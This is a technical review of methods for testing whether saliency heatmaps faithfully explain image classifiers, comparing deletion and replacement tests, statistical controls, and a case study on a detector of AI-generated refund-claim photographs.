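Seams are the best-documented cause. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2021) cut CIFAR-10 test images into 16 tiles and shuffled them. Every pixel still came from the same photograph, yet networks with ordinary training tended to classify the shuffled images as trucks, a category with strong horizontal and vertical edges. The researchers measured this bias with an index that takes the extra errors on the altered images and multiplies the share that goes to the most favoured category by the size of that category's increase. The index was 2.82 for shuffled images and 0.09 for images with random noise. Shuffling also destroys the object's shape, so some errors were inevitable, but lost evidence doesn't explain why so many of the images were labelled "truck". When the researchers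 retrained the networks without trucks and covered part of each image with a rectangle, the most favoured category became "boat".

Eckstein and colleagues blur the edges of their masks to hide the seam. A pixel halfway across a blurred edge is the average of the two images' pixels at that point. This works if both images show the same outline in the same place. If one outline is a few pixels to the side, both outlines show up faintly, as in a double exposure.

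Misaligned parts are the main difficulty when the source is a real photograph. Vandenhende and colleagues criticize the method of Goyal and colleagues because it can replace a bird's wing with another bird's head. Their remedy, described above, adds a term for the similarity of the two cells and searches several source images. The table shows the contribution of each part on the standard set of bird photographs, using a VGG-16 network.

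| Source images | Similarity term | Exchanges showing the same body part | Exchanges needed to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| One | Yes | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| Several | No | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| Several | Yes | 36.0% | 3.8 |

Even with both changes, nearly two thirds of the exchanges don't match. Some of these involve cells that show no labelled body part, which can be harmless. Better matching would probably not help much. When Vandenhende and colleagues replaced their similarity measure with a detector trained on marked body parts, the share of matching exchanges with one source image rose only from 22.0% to 22.2%. A single photograph may not show the body part needed for a match.

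With one source image, the similarity term raised the number of exchanges from 5.5 to 6.8, so the mismatched exchanges had been changing the decision in fewer steps. They may have carried stronger evidence, since the search could take it from anywhere in the source, or the network may have reacted to a head where a wing should be. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. There is some reason to suspect the second, though, because without the similarity term the exchanged regions showed the same body part in 17.2% of first exchanges but only 8.3% of all exchanges. The search seems to make odder choices as the hybrid moves away from the original.

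Exchanging cells inside the network avoids visible seams but creates a less obvious inconsistency. Each cell in this network depends on a window nearly as wide as the image, so neighbouring cells encode almost the same pixels. After an exchange, one cell encodes a cormorant while the cells around it encode an auklet. Probably no photograph could produce such a grid, and the later layers never received one in training.

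Mismatched lighting and scale result from the same lack of alignment. If a muzzle is 20 pixels wide in the original photograph and 60 in the one supplying the patch, copying by position pastes in part of a muzzle three times too large. Nobody seems to have measured this effect separately. Blücher and colleagues found that patches from other training images steeply lowered a network's confidence, but those patches introduced seams, wrong parts, wrong lighting and evidence for other categories all at once.

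Even a seamless hybrid can show something that doesn't exist. The class of a Disc-A image depends on the number of triangles. If a mask cuts through a triangle, it leaves a fragment, and there is no right answer to whether the fragment counts as a triangle. A husky with a wolf's muzzle has the same problem, but in that case the classifier's output is at least informative.

Image generators can leave fine patterns that cameras don't produce, and copying real pixels over these patterns may change the score simply by removing them. The DAC test applies its 0.8 cut-off only to the complete generated image, not to the hybrids. A confident prediction is also poor evidence that an image is familiar to the classifier, as the deletion experiments showed when the classifier confidently predicted crossword puzzles. Using the unedited version of an edited photograph as the source avoids most of these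 problems, but copying back only the pixels inside the edit's mask leaves any changes that spilled outside it.

### Measuring the shift

No published experiment seems to have compared how unfamiliar hybrids and images with deleted regions are to an image classifier, using the same regions and the same network. A suitable measure is affinity, which Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) define in *Affinity and Diversity*. For a network trained on unaltered images, affinity is its accuracy on altered images minus its accuracy on intact ones. Zero means no shift, and a negative value suggests that the altered images are off-distribution for that network.

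The published values don't settle the comparison between deletion and replacement. Blanking out a 16-by-16-pixel square in CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, gave an affinity below −15 percentage points. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett report −25.6 points for hybrids in which irregular blobs come from a second image. But the two studies used different networks, and the altered regions differ in shape and size. A hybrid also contains real evidence for a second category, so a network can be marked wrong for responding to that evidence. Affinity can't distinguish these errors from confusion about an unfamiliar image.

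The nearest measured comparison comes from language models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the words that an attribution map ranks highest so that the text supports a different label. A map scores better if rewriting fewer words changes the classification.

To check for unfamiliar texts, they measured the probability that the model under test assigned to each altered text. They flagged a text if it was less probable than 99% of the originals, so about 1% of the originals would be flagged too. The table gives the percentage of altered texts flagged for an instruction-tuned model on short film reviews, averaged over replacement rates from 10% to 50% of the words. The columns are three attribution methods, which choose different words to replace.

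| What happens to the chosen words | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest editor rewrites them | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Medium editor rewrites them | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Largest editor rewrites them | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Exchanged for a mask symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Exchanged for an "unknown word" symbol | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

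Replacement produces far fewer unfamiliar texts than the other ways of removing words. The row for deleted words is the most worrying for deletion tests, because the share of unfamiliar texts ranges from 19.9% to 81.4% depending on which map chose the words. An artefact that differs so much between maps can easily change their ranking. For this model, the rankings of the maps also agreed well between editors but poorly between the other ways of removing words.

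When the same model was fine-tuned on the reviews, however, at most 2.3% of texts were flagged under any method, including the mask symbol. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to damaged input. They also cite research showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect such damage, so the measure may have become less sensitive. But the rankings of the maps agreed across all the replacement methods for this model, which supports the conclusion that it had become resilient.

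The same advantage may not carry over to images. The editor generates words to suit the surrounding text, which is closer to generative fill than to copying pixels from a source image. Text also has no seams, lighting or scale for a replacement to mismatch. And the measure gives higher scores to probable text, which is what an editor learns to produce.

### What the classifier saw in training

Whether a hybrid is familiar also depends on how developers trained the classifier. Many training procedures alter the images on purpose. Random erasing covers a random rectangle with noise, and a close relative, Cutout, uses a blank square. A network trained this way has seen something like the images in a deletion test. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, instead fill the rectangle with pixels from the same position in a second training image:

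x̃ = M·x_A + (1 − M)·x_B

CutMix combines two images using a mask M that is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 outside it. The DAC test produces its hybrids with the same formula, so CutMix trains a network on images very similar to those in a replacement test.

Yun and colleagues tested how well ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways handled blanked and mixed images. On ImageNet photographs with a blank centre or border, both Cutout and CutMix reduced errors considerably. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although it trains the network on pasted patches and never on blanks. Yun and colleagues then mixed pairs of photographs and counted how often the network predicted neither of the two categories. CutMix reduced these errors too, but Cutout, which trains the network on blanks, made almost no difference.

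Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's results partly agree. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10. MixUp blends two whole images transparently, and FMix is a version of CutMix with irregular blobs instead of rectangles. The index measures the pull towards a single category.

| Training | Accuracy with 30% covered by patches from other images | Index, patches from other images | Index, black patches |
|---|---|---|---|
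| Ordinary | 48.0% | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| MixUp | 58.7% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| CutMix | 76.6% | 0.14 | 2.20 |
| FMix | 78.0% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The two index columns used patches of different sizes, so we can only compare networks within a column. With patches from other images, CutMix removes most of the pull and raises accuracy by nearly 29 points. With black patches, it has the strongest pull of the four networks. This seems to contradict Yun and colleagues, but it may not, because a network can make fewer errors overall while concentrating them in one category, and the figure of 2.20 has a large uncertainty (±0.81). FMix does well in both columns, so training on hybrids doesn't have to make blanks more troublesome.

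Training can also affect a deletion score, since a network that is robust to blanks should keep its class score high for longer as pixels are deleted, whichever map sets the order. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) compares networks trained on images altered in different ways, partly by how faithful their explanations are. A deletion score used in such a comparison would also reflect how robust each network is to blanks.

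Nobody seems to have measured how CutMix training affects a replacement test, but its labeling method suggests a problem. If CutMix replaces a quarter of a husky photograph with part of a cat photograph, the label becomes 75% husky and 25% cat. The label depends only on the area replaced, so a rectangle over the sky changes it as much as one of the same size over the muzzle.

If a network learned this rule perfectly and could always locate the rectangle, replacing any quarter of the image would lower the probability of "husky" by 0.25, and every saliency map would produce the same straight line and the same score. The test would be useless, even though the hybrids would be completely familiar to the network. Real networks don't learn the rule this well, since they can hardly detect one patch of blue sky inside another. Developers still have a reason to keep the rule. When Yun and colleagues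 gave each hybrid only the label of its larger part, the error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, rose from 14.47% to 15.89%.

### Shared evidence and rival evidence

Even if these problems were solved and every hybrid were in-distribution for the classifier, a replacement test would still measure something different from a deletion test, because its result depends on what the source image contains.

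Swapping evidence that both images share has no effect on the classifier's output. Goyal and colleagues rely on this to leave out the crown and neck, which their auklet shares with the cormorant. This suits the question "why an auklet and not a cormorant?" but is misleading for someone who wants to know what the classifier relied on. If a classifier recognises huskies mainly by snow, and the source photograph shows a wolf on snow, swapping the backgrounds has no effect, so the developer does not learn that the classifier relies on snow.

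Using many source images can still understate the importance of a feature that most of them share. Suppose losing the snow would lower the husky logit by 5, but 80% of the wolf photographs also show snow. Exchanging the background then removes the snow only 20% of the time, so it lowers the logit by an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1. If replacing the muzzle lowered the logit by 2, the muzzle would look twice as important as the snow. To detect the effect of the snow, the developer has to suspect it already and choose photographs of wolves without snow.

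The source can also add evidence for a rival category. This can happen by accident in a deletion test. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett describe a classifier that recognises a cat from many cues, so hiding the cat's ears shouldn't change the prediction, but the edges of the covering rectangle make the classifier predict "truck". In a replacement test the added evidence is deliberate, because the experimenter usually takes the source from the rival category.

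A probability can't distinguish lost evidence from rival evidence. Take a classifier with only two categories, husky and wolf.

| Image | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Probability of husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Hybrid that loses two units of husky evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hybrid that gains two units of wolf evidence | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the original region contained something the classifier was using. In the third, it may have contained nothing the classifier used, like the empty sky where Stable Diffusion added a wolf. A map that highlighted the region deserves credit only in the second row. Reporting both logits distinguishes the two cases.

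With this remedy, the experimenter could still confuse the last two rows, which differ only by a constant added to both logits, since (1, 1) plus 2 is (3, 3). Training on probabilities does little to constrain the overall level of the logits, so an unfamiliar image could shift them all and make one case look like the other. If the classifier has many categories, the experimenter can subtract the average logit of all the unrelated ones, such as teapots and school buses, from the husky and wolf logits. A fall in the adjusted husky logit then indicates lost evidence, and a rise in the adjusted wolf logit indicates rival evidence. The adjustment fails if the hybrid makes unrelated categories more likely by different amounts, but the experimenter could see that in the logits.

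### Checks on a replacement test

The most informative check may be to copy the same region from another image of the original class. Suppose the husky logit is 9 for the original photograph, 5 with a wolf's muzzle and 7.5 with another husky's muzzle. The second husky's muzzle should be about as good as the first, so the fall of 1.5 is a rough estimate of the damage done by seams, misalignment and lighting. Subtracting it from the fall of 4 leaves 2.5 for the difference between a husky's muzzle and a wolf's. The original's score cancels out of this calculation, which simply compares two hybrids:

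f(x with a husky's muzzle) − f(x with a wolf's muzzle) = 7.5 − 5 = 2.5.

The subtraction works only if both hybrids are damaged about equally, so the experimenter should average over several sources of each class. This check follows from the argument, and none of the replacement tests described here includes it.

Copying random regions of equal size is an established control. Eckstein and colleagues used it for images, with random maps, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used it for text. In the text experiment, with the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, 33.4% of the words had to be rewritten using the best map, compared with 44.6% using a random choice. The figure was 44.1% for KernelSHAP and 45.7% for integrated gradients, so neither was clearly better than chance. For images, copying scattered random pixels makes a different kind of hybrid from copying a compact region, so a stricter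 control would move the highlighted shape to another position and copy from there. With a classifier trained on CutMix, this control would also cancel any effect that depends only on area.

Zhu and colleagues have run an off-distribution detector on images with generated fills, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have done the equivalent for text. An experimenter could do the same for hybrids and deleted images made with identical masks, but the choice of detector could decide the outcome. An energy-based detector, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, rates an image as more familiar when log Σ exp(z) is larger. In the husky example, this value is 3.13 for the original, 1.69 for the hybrid with logits (1, 1) and 3.69 for the hybrid with logits (3, 3). The detector would therefore rate a hybrid that adds a wolf as more familiar than the original, and an image that has only lost evidence as less familiar.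 A detector based on the highest probability would rate the two altered images as equally unfamiliar, since that probability is 0.5 for both.

Detectors that use the classifier's confidence also depend on how the classifier was trained. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues used one to tell familiar images from images of other kinds. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 87.3 with ordinary training, 68.7 with Cutout and 94.4 with CutMix. A better choice would be the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, which Picard and colleagues used for deletion. However, a hybrid of two classes may legitimately lie far from both.

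A less demanding check is to count how often the network predicts a third category. If it classifies a hybrid of a husky and a wolf as a jigsaw puzzle, neither image supplied the evidence for that class. Yun and colleagues published this count as a measure of a network's robustness, and it could be used to screen hybrids with little change. It catches only severe cases, because an artefact that happens to favour wolves would look like a successful replacement.

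Varying the source is the check with the most published support. Goyal and colleagues found that even another photograph of the same species can change the answer. Vandenhende and colleagues search several sources at once and keep the exchange that works best. Their results suggest that this led the search towards the bird more often, although more sources could also have given it more artefacts to choose from. With several sources and no similarity term, the share of replaced cells near a labelled body part rose from 54.6% to 65.6%. To test a map, though, an experimenter should average over the sources instead of keeping the best one, and report how much the effect varies. For example, an average effect of 2 over ten wolves is informative about the region if the effects range from 1.8 to 2.2, but if they range from −1 to 5, the choice of wolf matters more than the region does.

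## Controls, and a test of heatmaps on a detector of AI-generated images

In their breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues repeated the deletion test with several fills. The area under the confidence curve for Grad-CAM, where lower is better, was 0.347 with a black fill and 0.336 when they blocked patches inside the transformer. A random order scored 0.355 with the black fill and 0.512 with blocking, so Grad-CAM was barely better than chance with the black fill and much better with blocking, even though its own scores were similar. HiResCAM, one of the six maps, scored 0.358 with the black fill, slightly worse than random.

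A raw score depends on both the map and how easily the classifier's output falls when anything is deleted. A classifier-blind control, a map made without using the classifier, estimates the second effect. The usual controls are random noise, a blob at the centre and an edge detector. The blob does well if photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and the edge detector does well if deleting outlines is enough to lower the output.

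Which control is hardest to beat depends on the test. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested maps for video classifiers. When regions were ranked within the frames of one set of short clips, insertion minus deletion was 0.101 for the centre-blob control and −0.031 for random noise. The paper also checked whether each map's highest-ranked frame fell within the relevant step of an instructional video. For the smallest network, random noise succeeded in 50.3% of clips and the centre control in only 7.3%. Layer-CAM, an established class activation method, succeeded in 37.0%, so it would have seemed to work if compared only with the centre control, even though it did worse than random noise.

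### Comparing maps on the same images

A small deletion changes the predicted category for some images and barely affects the prediction for others, so an experimenter should compare the map with the control on each image separately. The following example uses four made-up photographs.

| Photograph | Fall in logit with the map | Fall with a random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
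| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 2.55 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

If we treat the two columns of falls as separate samples, the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of 1.42 and could easily be chance. But the map beat the random order on every photograph, by 0.1 to 0.4, and the standard error of the paired differences is only 0.065.

Poolpol and colleagues give an interval for each map instead of for the differences between maps. With a white fill, the interval is 0.358 to 0.389 for Grad-SAM and 0.383 to 0.435 for the random baseline. These overlap slightly, but both come from the same scans, so an interval for the paired difference might well exclude zero. Their intervals are also wider than necessary, because they average the upper and lower limits for the three diagnostic categories. If the three averages are independent and about equally uncertain,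 the interval for their mean should be only 58% as wide.

Kuturin and colleagues compute paired intervals with a bootstrap. They draw as many photographs as their sample contains, at random and allowing repeats, and average the differences. They do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Near-duplicate photographs make such an interval too narrow. Their 368 edited photographs show only 217 distinct scenes, and when they drew whole scenes instead of single photographs, the intervals for their localisation scores widened by 4.8% to 63.7%.

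An interval above zero means the map's average advantage probably isn't due to the choice of photographs. The interval doesn't account for changes in the fill or classifier.

### Scores that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, showed how unreliable these scores can be. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, comparing the orders given by four kinds of saliency map with the order given by an edge detector and the average of 100 random orders. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked first if they filled the deleted pixels with the mean colour, but SHAP ranked first if they used random colours. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked last and the edge detector was one of the two best.

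A map made without the classifier therefore did better than most of the real ones on a test of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps give low values to large areas of plain colour, which an experimenter can fill with the mean colour without losing much. The classifier's confidence, which was above 0.99 on 59% of the images, also affected the results. Gradient times input and SHAP did worse than random on the least-relevant-first test overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 0.8.

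They also asked whether different images lead to the same ranking of maps, using a statistic from psychological testing called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 if every image ranks the maps identically and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than those of the real maps.

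The average can be reliable even when alpha is low. If one map beats another on 60% of 10,000 images and loses by similar margins on the rest, its average advantage is clear, but it is still the worse map on 40% of the images. Alpha matters to someone interpreting a single heatmap, and the interval matters to someone choosing a method for a large collection. Tomsett and colleagues caution that a single network can only illustrate that the scores can be unreliable.

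Some scores are more consistent. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a mosaic and measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell on the photographs of the right category. For a ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 when the network told cats from sports cars and 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole. For an older network, VGG11, it was below 0.6 on every dataset. A consistent score can still be a bad one, because, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a map with all its relevance on a single pixel could score perfectly.

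*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, by Gevaert and colleagues, extended the comparison to eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They compared every method with a random map on the same images, using paired t-tests corrected for the number of methods tested. On handwritten digits, most methods beat the random map on nearly every score. Several did much worse on pictures of clothing, although the images were the same size and the network had the same design.

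Even closely related methods ranked differently on different datasets. DeepSHAP, a slower method built on DeepLift, beat DeepLift on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images by most scores, but on handwritten digits it lost on a majority of images by almost all scores. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should test methods on their own data and not rely on published rankings. They used random maps as their control and suggest an edge detector as a harder control.

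Different scores correlated weakly with one another, as Tomsett and colleagues had found, but versions of the same score with different fills agreed fairly well. Deletion scores using the mean colour correlated at 0.87 with those using blur and 0.85 with those using random values. These correlations can be consistent with Picard and colleagues' finding that the fill changes the ranking of maps, because Gevaert and colleagues computed them across images for one method at a time and then averaged over methods. Suppose map A scores 1, 5 and 9 on three images with blur and 2, 6 and 10 with the mean colour, while map B scores 2, 6 and 10 with blur and 1, 5 and 9 with the mean colour. Each map's scores correlate perfectly between the fills, but which map scores higher depends on the fill. The high correlations may mostly reflect that some images are easier to disrupt than others.

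### The same maps on two detectors

Kuturin and colleagues applied these controls to heatmaps from their detector of AI-generated images. Customers of an online marketplace can claim refunds with AI-generated photographs of damaged goods, and a moderator who rejects a claim needs to justify the decision. The researchers asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for the detector's classification.

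The researchers ran the test on two versions of the detector. Both combine a large pretrained image encoder, left unchanged, with 44 hand-designed statistics and a small trained network, the head. For the first version, the researchers re-encoded only the AI-generated photographs in the training set, and the detector learned to recognise the re-encoding. When given generated files in their native format, it assigned a median probability of 0.0004 that they were AI-generated. For the second version, the researchers put both real and generated training photographs through the same final encoding. Of the 368 edited photographs, the first detector flagged 19 and the second flagged 142.

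The causal test was a deletion test with a blur fill, scored by AOPC. Each map's advantage was its score minus the score of a random map on the same photograph. A map passed if the 95% interval for this advantage lay above zero.

The first detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map passed on these photographs. Two of 13 methods passed on 60 fully generated images, about as many as chance would produce in 26 comparisons. On the second detector, 12 of 15 methods passed on 200 edited photographs and 8 of 15 passed on 60 generated images. The two controls, the centre blob and the edge detector, did not pass on either set.

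The table shows some of the results for the second detector, with intervals in brackets. The last column measures overlap with the edited area.

| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | — |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
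| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.112 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
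| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

Attention rollout multiplies the encoder's attention weights across its layers. The researchers developed the region ensemble and the pooling decomposition themselves. The ensemble combines three maps over groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and the decomposition divides the encoder's summary of the image among the image's patches.

These intervals come from drawing single photographs, so they are somewhat too narrow for the edited set. All 12 would stay above zero even if each widened by 63.7%, the largest widening among the intervals for the localisation scores, but the interval for pooling decomposition would be only just above zero.

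Kuturin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two detectors to saturation. The first detector gave nearly every edited photograph a negative logit that hardly varied. If a detector detects no evidence of AI in a picture, deleting a region can't remove any, and a map has no evidence by which to rank regions. On the first detector, for example, RISE produced no positive relevance for exactly the 96 photographs that the detector had classified as real.

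Saturation can't be the full explanation, because 12 maps still passed on the second detector, which flagged only 75 of its 200 edited photographs. Reporting the advantages separately for the 75 flagged photographs and the 125 missed ones would test the explanation more directly. The table omits the overlap score for RISE because RISE gave positive relevance on only five of the 200 photographs.

The first detector's results were also very imprecise. The advantage of occlusion was −0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.23, which includes the 0.176 measured on the second detector. The interval is about ten times as wide as the later one, and having half as many photographs would explain a factor of only 1.4. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of maps is a property of the detector. Their results show more firmly that the detector determines whether a ranking can be measured. Occlusion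 could have had the same advantage on both detectors, with noise hiding it on the first.

### Passing without the detector's head

Attention rollout came third on both sets of images, but it uses only the encoder's attention, not the trained head. Both detectors share the same frozen encoder, so rollout produces the same map of a given photograph for either detector, and would do so even for a classifier of cats and dogs built on that encoder. Two more of the 12 maps that passed on edited photographs don't use the head either. One shows the attention in the encoder's last layer, and the other marks patches that the encoder represents unusually.

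These maps contain information about the detector because the encoder is part of it, and blurring the regions the encoder attends to changes everything computed from them. But only the head learned to tell real photographs from generated ones, so a map can outperform random noise without containing any information about that decision. A map from the same encoder with an untrained head would be a stricter control for a moderator's purpose.

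The centre blob is also a harder control to beat than random noise on the edited photographs, at least by its point estimate. Kuturin and colleagues don't report paired comparisons with the blob on the causal test. Five maps (the top four in the table and one component of the region ensemble) have intervals entirely above the blob's, so they would very probably pass. The other seven have intervals that overlap the blob's and would need the paired comparison.

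On generated images, blurring the centre lowered the score less than blurring random patches. Evidence of AI generation is a fine texture spread over the whole picture, so it isn't concentrated in the centre. The shape of the deletion may matter too, since random maps scatter the blurred patches while the centre map keeps them together.

### From blur to mean colour

Kuturin and colleagues' own standard requires an advantage under more than one fill, but all the results for the second detector use blur. Occlusion maps are also made by blurring patches, which gives them an advantage when the test uses the same fill. The shared fill can't explain every success, because attention rollout uses no fill.

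The researchers tried a second fill on the first detector. The table shows the advantage over random for their region-based maps and two controls.

| Map | Blur, 368 photographs | Mean colour, 120 of the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.755 (−2.590 to 0.423) | 2.359 (−0.154 to 6.561) |
| Compact region | −1.055 (−3.733 to 0.674) | 0.781 (−0.30 to 2.27) |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 (−2.932 to 0.566) | 1.798 (−0.464 to 5.421) |
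| Centre blob | −0.761 | 1.412 (−0.250 to 3.849) |
| Edge detector | 0.204 (−0.103 to 0.592) | −0.659 (−2.89 to 0.74) |

The point estimates for all three region-based maps changed from negative to positive, but every mean-colour interval includes zero. The estimates for the centre blob and the edge detector also changed sign. With blur, the region-based maps had negative estimates even on the 120 photographs alone, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the reversal. A few extreme photographs might explain it, since with the mean colour the single-region map had an average advantage of 2.359 but a median of −0.077, and it beat random on only 53 of the 120.

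The researchers' scaling may produce such extremes. According to their appendix, they normalise scores using the intact photograph and the completely filled one. If filling the whole picture moves the logit by only 0.01, a fall of 0.02 partway through counts as 2. They flag photographs where the total change is too small, but less severe cases could still dominate an average. If the published advantages are scaled this way, they are shares of the total change, not logits.

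Kuturin and colleagues tested a second fill, the mean colour, only on the first detector, so it is unknown whether the 12 successes on the second detector would hold under that fill. Their conclusion says that the advantage of the region-based maps reversed under the second fill, but this reversal happened on the first detector, where those maps had no advantage to begin with.

### Strong effects, weak overlap

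Occlusion passes the causal test but scores lower than the centre blob on overlap with the edited area. Pooling decomposition passes on both sets of images, yet its overlap score is lower than that of random noise. The overlap score is average precision: pixels are ranked by their values in the map, and the share of top-ranked pixels inside the edited area is averaged over the possible cut-offs. A random map scores roughly the share of the picture that the edit covers.

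An early version of the researchers' code stretched the maps over the full photograph, although the detector receives only a central square. In a run on all 368 photographs, correcting this raised the region ensemble's overlap from 0.398 to 0.489, but it also raised the random map's overlap from 0.131 to 0.175. The random control therefore showed that part of the improvement was not specific to the ensemble.

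The region ensemble and the centre blob perform about equally well overall, but which one does better depends on the size of the edit. In paired comparisons on the first detector, the ensemble beat the blob by 0.098 (0.026 to 0.169) on small edits, covering 1 to 5% of the picture, and lost by 0.160 (0.093 to 0.238) on edits covering more than 35%. The blob would therefore be little help to a moderator looking for a small forged crack near the edge of a photograph.

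Kuturin and colleagues would show moderators the region ensemble, which they describe as a localiser rather than an explanation. Localisation for the detector as a whole is much worse than the figures in the table. When they scored every photograph the detector missed as zero, the ensemble's overlap fell from 0.466 to 0.200, compared with 0.175 for the blob.

Occlusion's poor overlap could mean that its maps are imprecise, or that the detector uses evidence outside the edit. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) gives good reason to take the second possibility seriously. It describes an experiment on photographs edited by diffusion models, which compress and rebuild the whole picture and leave a faint trace even in areas that look untouched. When the experimenters restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edit and kept the generated content, the performance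 of 14 detectors and two commercial services fell towards chance. A map that outlines only the edit would misrepresent the evidence such a detector uses.

### What the original photograph could have tested

Kuturin and colleagues could have checked this on their own detector with a replacement test. In their appendix, they say they replace pixels with those from a paired source image, but none of the causal results they report use this method.

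The test would restore regions of each edited photograph from its unedited version and record the change in the detector's logit. Suppose the detector gives these logits, where positive means AI-generated.

| Photograph | Logit |
|---|---|
| Edited | 3 |
| Edited, with the original restored inside the edit | 2 |
| Edited, with the original restored outside the edit | −3 |
| Original | −4 |

Restoring the edited area lowers the logit by 1, and restoring everything else lowers it by 6. This detector relies mainly on the trace in the background, so a map that highlighted the background would be right, even though it barely overlapped the edit. Restoring regions in the order given by a map would test the map itself. The map would have to outperform a control, the pixel difference between the two versions, as in the DAC test.

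The pairs would also help with saturation. If a detector gives the edited and original photographs nearly the same logit, there is no difference to explain, and the experimenter can leave the pair out. The 60 fully generated images have no pixel-aligned original, so this test wouldn't work on them.

Compression is the first obstacle. The original and edited files reached the collection by different routes, and the researchers then stored them in a lossy format, so their backgrounds may not match exactly. The two versions differ by a median of 1.58 on a scale of 0 to 255 outside the requested area, compared with 59.0 inside it. People wouldn't notice a difference as small as 1.58, but a detector might. When the researchers saved 3,000 real and generated files in eight different ways, 33% of the files crossed the second detector's threshold under at least one of them. Restoring a region could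 therefore change the score because the restored pixels had been compressed differently. An experimenter could estimate this effect by restoring an equally large area that the editing tool had left unchanged.

The other obstacle is that some edits spill outside the requested area. The median spill was 34.5% for OpenAI's gpt-image-2, which added objects to scenes, compared with 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. In 37 of the 368 cases, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. An experimenter who restored only the masked area might therefore wrongly conclude that the detector does not respond to gpt-image-2's edits. Any comparison between the inside and outside of the mask should report each tool separately.

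Generated fills would avoid these problems with pairs, but Kuturin and colleagues rule them out because a diffusion model would add the trace that the detector looks for. Suppose the detector correctly flags a photograph because of a generated crack, with a logit of 3. If a correct map highlights the crack and the experimenter replaces it with a generated intact surface, the logit stays at 3 because the new pixels are generated too. If another map wrongly highlights a real patch of table, filling that patch adds evidence of AI and might raise the logit to 4. It would then appear that the crack had no effect on the logit and that the table was evidence that the photograph was real.
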